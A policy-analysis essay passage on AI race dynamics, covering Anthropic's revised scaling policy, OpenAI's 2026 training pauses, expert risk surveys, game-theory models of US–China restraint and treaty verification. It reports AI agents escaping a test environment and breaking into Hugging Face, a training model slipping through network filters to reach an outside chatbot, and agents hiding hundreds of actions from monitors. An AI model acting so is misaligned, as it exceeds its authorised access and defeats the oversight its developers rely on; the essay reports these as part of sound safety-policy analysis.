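Such promises were common by then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to release a model with what it calls High capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For models at the next level, Critical, it also required safeguards during development. The framework allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more careful than that developer.

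Anthropic made its promise in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set levels of capability and the protections each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it had to pause. For example, it would have had to wait if it was about to train a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but hadn't yet secured its computers against theft.

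People disagreed about whether Anthropic had promised to pause alone. Someone who took "significant responsibility" for the 2026 change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published the same day, that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. A commenter on the essay cited an earlier description of such commitments, which said developers would delay "if needed", and thought it strange to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

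Anthropic's own account supports the commenter. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the previous policy committed the company to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic could always change the policy, but the commitment held until it did.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do later.

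The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has to publish a safety roadmap, whose targets are public goals rather than firm commitments, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. It aims to have outsiders review the reports. For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that its models are safe, but it no longer guarantees that it will meet that standard if other developers don't.

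Anthropic will still delay in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors. The two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year, measured at the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
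| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To be at least as careful as they are, and to delay until it is |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a competitor whose precautions are weak or unknown. The race argument is strongest in this situation, which is probably also the most common. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

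Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how large a lead must be to count as "significant." Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs five months to make its safety case. It would start to delay development, but could resume before finishing the safety work, once it judged that its remaining lead was too small. This is similar to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead for safety work, except that he wanted the leader to build a large lead first.

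The second promise depends on evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive developer can cancel it. If each of four competitors independently had a 90 per cent chance of providing good evidence, the chance that all four would do so is only about 66 per cent. The promise still gives developers a reason to show each other their safety work, because a company that provides evidence can oblige another to be more careful.

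Anthropic's argument is strongest if its rivals are much less careful. In that situation, a developer that pauses makes it more likely that a less careful one finishes first, which is the case Shulman defended in 2008. But Anthropic's competitors also publish safety policies, and in Gan's model, which assumes that the laboratories are equally careful, a single laboratory that slows down lowers the overall risk even though its two rivals carry on. Anthropic gave no estimate of how much more dangerous its competitors are, so outsiders can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

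The company has since revised the policy several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The nearest rival is another American company

Anthropic's stated reason would apply to a Chinese laboratory as well as to OpenAI or Google, but the American companies are much closer behind Anthropic. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that in mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on Artificial Analysis's combined index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. The best Chinese model had 47 that month. If these scores are a fair guide, an American competitor would overtake Anthropic long before a Chinese one did.

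In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned staff that Google's progress could cause "temporary economic headwinds". The Decoder's *As Google pulls ahead, OpenAI's comeback plan is codenamed 'Shallotpeat'* reports that he promised the company would catch up, and that it was already developing a new model. He also told most of the research team to stay focused on superintelligence. Soon afterwards OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

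These reports show that a commercial rival can make OpenAI hurry. They don't show that it cut safety work in order to do so.

### Appeals to China

Companies talk more about China when they speak to the US government. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the American lead over China was narrowing, citing DeepSeek as an example. It asked for relief from the growing number of state AI laws and for protection of its right to train on copyrighted material, which it presented as necessary for staying ahead. Google also wanted federal rules to replace state ones and copyright exceptions for training. It complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks.

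Both companies were objecting to outside rules, some of which would have had little effect on safety. Neither asked to do less alignment research. OpenAI was also fighting copyright lawsuits at the time, so it had a strong commercial reason to want the copyright protection whatever China did. Its concern about China could still have been sincere, but the submissions are better evidence that companies use China to argue against regulation than that fear of China makes them cut safety work.

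When the Chinese company DeepSeek released version 3.2 of its model in late 2025, it didn't mention any safety testing in the accompanying documents. The newsletter Transformer called this extremely irresponsible if DeepSeek had skipped the tests, though the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Transformer also observed that the release strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners on safety, because if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, one more may seem to make little difference. That reasoning is weak when the American model is more capable, since it can do harm that the Chinese one can't.

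Chinese developers have published more about safety since then. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis that found only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. In the following weeks, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for the most serious risks. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model. Thorbecke thinks such work weakens what she calls America's "but-China" argument.

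She doubts the recent trend will be enough. But an American company that justifies its own haste by citing Chinese carelessness now has to explain why these examples don't count.

### Companies that slowed down

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 while its competitors continued. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Early evidence also suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cyberattacks. OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run until smaller runs gave it more evidence of alignment.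 OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its models better and extend its monitoring. It admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the models being monitored. This is one of the few published figures for the resources a safety measure requires at a leading laboratory.

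The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. A model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and used it to question an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown OpenAI expected didn't happen, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

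That pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of how it tested its defences. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its networks and resumed training on 1 October. It said the tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

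OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes a separate review in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

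OpenAI restarted training because it thought it could contain its models better, not because it had solved alignment. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it wrote that it still can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on isolation and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Isolation is useful safety work but not safety theory, since OpenAI can't learn from it what a model would do if it got out.

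In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it did so because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. The company continued to release other models. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that two had come out the week before and that OpenAI promised more soon.

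About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it had lost ground to two American competitors. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic's latest model had beaten the older GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's had a higher score on the combined index and a lower price. This might have happened even if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1, so the figures don't show how much withholding it hurt OpenAI. Withholding it didn't put China ahead, though, since even the older GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, 10 points above the best Chinese model.

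The training pauses were too short to erase a lead over China of six to seven months. They took 25 days in total, about an eighth of that lead, and some research continued during them. They are therefore good evidence that a leading company can pause briefly and stay ahead of China, but weak evidence about whether it could pause for a year and do the same.

Anthropic also slowed down. On 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic later told Axios, a news site, that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The article also reports the company's statement that it may hold back a model even at a commercial cost. Neither the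 August pauses nor the training delay appears to have depended on whether Anthropic was ahead, so in this respect it acted more cautiously than its new policy requires.

Both companies acted after their systems had caused incidents or shown unexpected abilities. OpenAI has since repeated that it will slow or stop whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, and it presents the August pause as an example of keeping that commitment. But so far it has stopped only when it thought weeks of engineering could fix the problem. The commitment would be harder to keep if a fault might take years to fix and a competitor were close behind.

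### What experts expect from competition

A larger group of experts has tried to estimate how much harm competition might do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds in late 2025, with 272 participants, and covered 24 risks from AI. For each risk, experts in that area estimated how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years.

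The study defines "competitive dynamics" as a race in which developers or "state-like actors" build and deploy AI rapidly for economic or strategic advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The severity scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm means, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five most severe risks:

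| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Competition tied for first in severity, but experts thought it less likely to end in catastrophe than three of the other risks. That difference is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competition and 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

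The experts also expected precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, compared with a little over two-fifths for dangerous capabilities and for weapons. If they are right, the premise that nothing can slow both sides is too pessimistic. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and organisations, so some experts may have imagined a treaty between the United States and China, and others a few rules for companies at home.

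The study also asked all 272 experts to name the three risks that worried them most, and competition wasn't among the five most common answers. Many may see competition as a cause of other dangers. Participants mentioned race pressure and the advantage of being first when they explained the most severe risks.

These figures are opinions about the future, not a record of what companies have done. A loss of $100 billion would be far less serious than the accidents that worry most critics of racing. Because the definition covers both companies and states, the study can't show which kind of competition is more dangerous.

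### Why motive is hard to establish

A company may release a model a month early because it fears China, fears Google or wants to please its investors. Altman's memo about Google doesn't show which of these matters most to OpenAI, because a message to staff about products would naturally mention other companies' products, just as a submission to the White House would naturally mention China.

National security gives a company reason to build powerful models, guard them from theft and supply them to the government, but much less reason to hurry a public launch or cut prices. OpenAI charged 20 per cent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor and released it days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing could be a coincidence, but commercial rivalry explains such a launch better than national security does.

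Companies can also have mixed motives for slowing down. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is both a safety problem and a bad product, so OpenAI had two reasons to hold back GPT-6.1. A company whose agents have broken into another firm's computers also has to think about lawsuits and regulators. Thorbecke suggests that American companies may be realising they can't please investors with products too dangerous to release.

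In November, Axios reported that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer thought their companies' unreleased models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, and several feared that executives might put profit ahead of safety. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026) summarises the report. These are anonymous fears about future decisions, so they don't show that executives have already put profit first. But these employees know far more about the unreleased models than outsiders do.

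One proposal was to keep the most advanced models for internal use. This would prevent customers from misusing them, but a company could still race its competitors in private. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe.

A rule that applied equally to every American developer would be a better test of motive. If all of them had to wait three months, a company worried about Google would lose no ground to it, but one worried about China would lose about half of a six- or seven-month lead. In July 2026, according to Infobae, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of development. In September Altman endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress.

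This suggests that the leaders of both companies see their own contest as a large part of the problem. But it is easy to support a rule that nobody has written, and they could still oppose a specific one. Their response to a specific rule would also help show which remedy would work. If companies hurry mainly because of each other, an American law could remove most of the pressure, but if they hurry mainly because of China, the law would also need some assurance about what China will do.

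## Restraint, agreement and the charge of unilateral disarmament

Whether anything can slow both sides depends partly on how dangerous each side thinks racing is. This table uses the scores from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with the United States' score first in each cell and China's second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

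Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3.

These scores leave out accidents. Suppose both governments believe that if either of them races, there is a 50 per cent chance of an accident that leaves both with 0. Their average scores are then half as high in every cell where somebody races:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
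| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back, but it still does better by racing if China races. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the accident risk exceeds 25 per cent, because racing alone is then worth less than 3.

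Each side needs less confidence that the other will hold back as the risk of an accident rises. If that risk is 30 per cent, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 88 per cent likely to do the same. The required likelihood falls to 50 per cent when the accident risk is 50 per cent, and to 20 per cent when the risk is 75 per cent. These thresholds apply if losing to the rival is as bad as an accident. A government that feared its rival less would need less confidence.

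In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the race has no winner, because a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its makers. If they are right, every outcome in which somebody races is worth about 0. A government that believed them would gain nothing by racing, even if it was sure its rival would race. But holding back alone wouldn't save it if the rival went ahead, so Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban.

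Governments can prefer restraint without being that pessimistic. Rendall and colleagues also warn of a race "that all humanity could lose", but they treat loss of control as a serious risk, not a certainty.

### Both sides have to believe it

The race can resume if even one government doubts the risk. Suppose the United States puts the chance of an accident at 50 per cent and China puts it at 10 per cent. China then expects a payoff of 3.6 if it races alone and 1.8 if both race, in each case more than it would get by holding back. The United States expects China to race and so races too, even though it thinks disaster is as likely as not.

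Governments can't fix this just by saying they are worried. In both tables, each side scores higher when the other holds back, so a government that secretly planned to race would still want its rival to think racing was too dangerous. Test results that the rival's own scientists can repeat are more convincing.

Many people at American AI companies believe the danger is high. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

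The two presidents' beliefs are less clear, and neither man has given a probability. Trump dismissed such fears in September because he expected advanced AI to stay under human control, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. In November he called the technology "almost completely good" but also said it might be "too super". Xi Jinping told him that month that AI must always remain under human control.

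### What the critics of racing proposed

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more people signed later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted to prepare for later coordination and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Notebookcheck adds that they wanted a slowdown that governments could verify, not just promise.

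They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position the same way.

A government can relieve that pressure among its own companies. The United States had already delayed some releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. These delays applied only to release, so the companies could keep training.

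Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, went further than the letter. MeriTalk quotes his central sentence: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." ANI, an Indian news agency, lists his three steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026): companies would admit outside evaluators, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

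On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. He also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause and prohibit superintelligence.

| Proposal | Would the United States slow down alone? |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter: develop tools for a later slowdown | No, nobody slows down yet |
| Amodei's first step: outside evaluators inside companies | No, evaluation needn't slow development |
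| Amodei's second step: companies coordinate their pace | Yes, if only American companies take part |
| Amodei's third step: international cooperation | No |
| Sanders's bill: pause until safeguards are in place | Yes, unless other countries do the same |
| Sanders's agreement between Trump and Xi | No |

### What officials rejected

On 23 September, hours before Xi arrived in the United States, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, answered the calls for a slowdown. He accepted that AI has risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He also said American technology companies were ahead and would stay ahead.

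Of the six proposals, Stanley's objection applies only to Sanders's bill and to an agreement among American companies that left out Chinese ones. "Disarmament" is misleading even for those two, because the United States would keep every model and weapon it already had. If Stanley is right that the country is ahead, it has some time to work on safety before a rival catches up.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race that the United States must not lose, according to Népszava, which cites Politico. He said winning it was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks. His claim is about the stakes and doesn't rule out an agreement. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that an AI that escapes and damages computer systems would threaten the Pentagon as much as anyone else. He thought the department was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided its responsibility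 to assess this one.

Trump rejected more than Stanley did. In September he argued that China would benefit from American restrictions, an objection to one-sided restraint. But at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which could include restraint by both sides. A government that rejects domestic limits because China won't accept them, and also rejects international limits, helps ensure that nothing can slow both sides.

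Trump's position may be changing. On 20 November, after meeting Xi, he announced that the US and China would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would cover, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement to slow down would have to cover chips, the data centres that hold them, and the training runs inside.

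Very few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so exporting countries can estimate how many a buyer has received. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Rented chips are easier to monitor than smuggled ones, because the data centre's owner can report who uses them.

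China also makes its own chips, which inspectors would have to count at the factory. Trump has said that if the United States stops selling chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Export controls may therefore protect the American lead now but make China's chips harder to count later.

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because of their size, power lines and cooling equipment. A developer could split its chips among several smaller buildings, although training a large model across distant sites is harder.

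Training runs are the hardest to check. The same chips can train a stronger model, do safety research or serve customers, and these uses look similar from outside the building. A pause that allowed safety research would be even harder to enforce, because an experiment on making a model follow instructions can also make it more capable.

Inspectors with access could require a developer to save copies of a model at regular intervals during training. They could then rerun a randomly chosen stretch of the training from one copy and check whether it produces the next. That could expose a false report about a declared run, but it wouldn't reveal a run the developer had hidden. A limit on computing power would also have to fall over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips.

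Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that even tests of its abilities are imprecise. They also think advanced AI could help monitor an arms control agreement, though each side would then have to trust the AI.

Today outsiders can find large data centres, estimate chip deliveries and test released models, but they have no established way to confirm that a foreign government isn't training a more powerful model in secret. Monitoring is difficult even when a developer cooperates, and reviewers found blind spots in OpenAI's system. Amodei wants evaluators inside companies, where they could see unreleased models that satellites can't detect. But neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust evaluators chosen by the other's companies.

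### Where cheating would pay

In the assurance game, a government that believes in the danger scores 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing alone, so it has no reason to cheat on an agreement it expects its rival to keep. But a government that has privately decided the danger is small would gain by cheating.

Breaking the agreement could also become more tempting if the agreement works. Suppose safety research during a pause cuts the accident risk of racing from 50 to 20 per cent. Racing alone is then worth 3.2, and the prisoner's dilemma returns, so the agreement would need stricter inspection to survive.

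A cheater might not need many chips. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress. A developer that secretly ran a quarter of its research chips would therefore still work at half speed, and one that ran 7 per cent would work at about a quarter speed.

Cheating on an agreement to stop would be most dangerous near the end of development. At full speed, the developer in Gan's model takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point on the capability scale and only about 3 more to finish. If it agreed to stop halfway but secretly kept going with a quarter of its research chips, it would finish in five to six months, which annual inspections could easily miss. Gan assumed these relationships rather than measured them, but they suggest that an agreement signed early would give inspectors much more time to catch a cheater. Fudenberg and Koh likewise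 found that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

### A treaty that held and a treaty that failed

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban underground tests too, but those can be hard to tell apart from earthquakes, so the Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviets offered three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the agreement.

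None of the three countries tested in the atmosphere again. The treaty needed no inspectors because an atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect. But all three kept testing underground for decades, so the treaty didn't stop them from developing new weapons. China and France refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 treaty on biological weapons. The treaty had no system of inspections, and a laboratory that studies germs for vaccines can look much like one that studies them for weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

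A hidden training run needn't leave any trace outside the building, which makes it more like a germ laboratory than an atmospheric nuclear test. An AI agreement could start with what countries can already detect, such as very large data centres. Like the 1963 test ban treaty, it would push some activity out of sight, but it would also make cheating slower and more expensive.

### The US–China dialogue

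In September, the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but they haven't agreed to limit training or to inspect each other. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI but is otherwise nearly identical, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House gave no start date for the channel and didn't say which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

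In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described broader aims shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes his hope that the two countries would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This exchange would do more than any other part of the dialogue to build a shared belief about the danger, because each side could run the other's tests on its own models.

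Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Xinhua mentioned neither this pledge nor joint guardrails. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

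The military pledge would also leave both countries free to train models as fast as they liked. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules broke understandings between the two presidents.

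Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be about as much as the relationship could support. He argued that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder. The November announcements went slightly further, but they were mostly spoken promises. The White House had said the next exchange in the dialogue would take place by November, and there appears to be no public record of a session separate from the summit. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

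### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, form internal teams to check those controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

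Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December. By then, they are also to announce how they will monitor their models' alignment "around critical areas" and prevent the models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim for a first board review by the same date.

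These commitments are one-sided, since no Chinese company has signed. The administration evidently doesn't regard every unilateral safety measure as disarmament, even though audits and monitoring take staff and computing power. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, and its report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due at the beginning of February.
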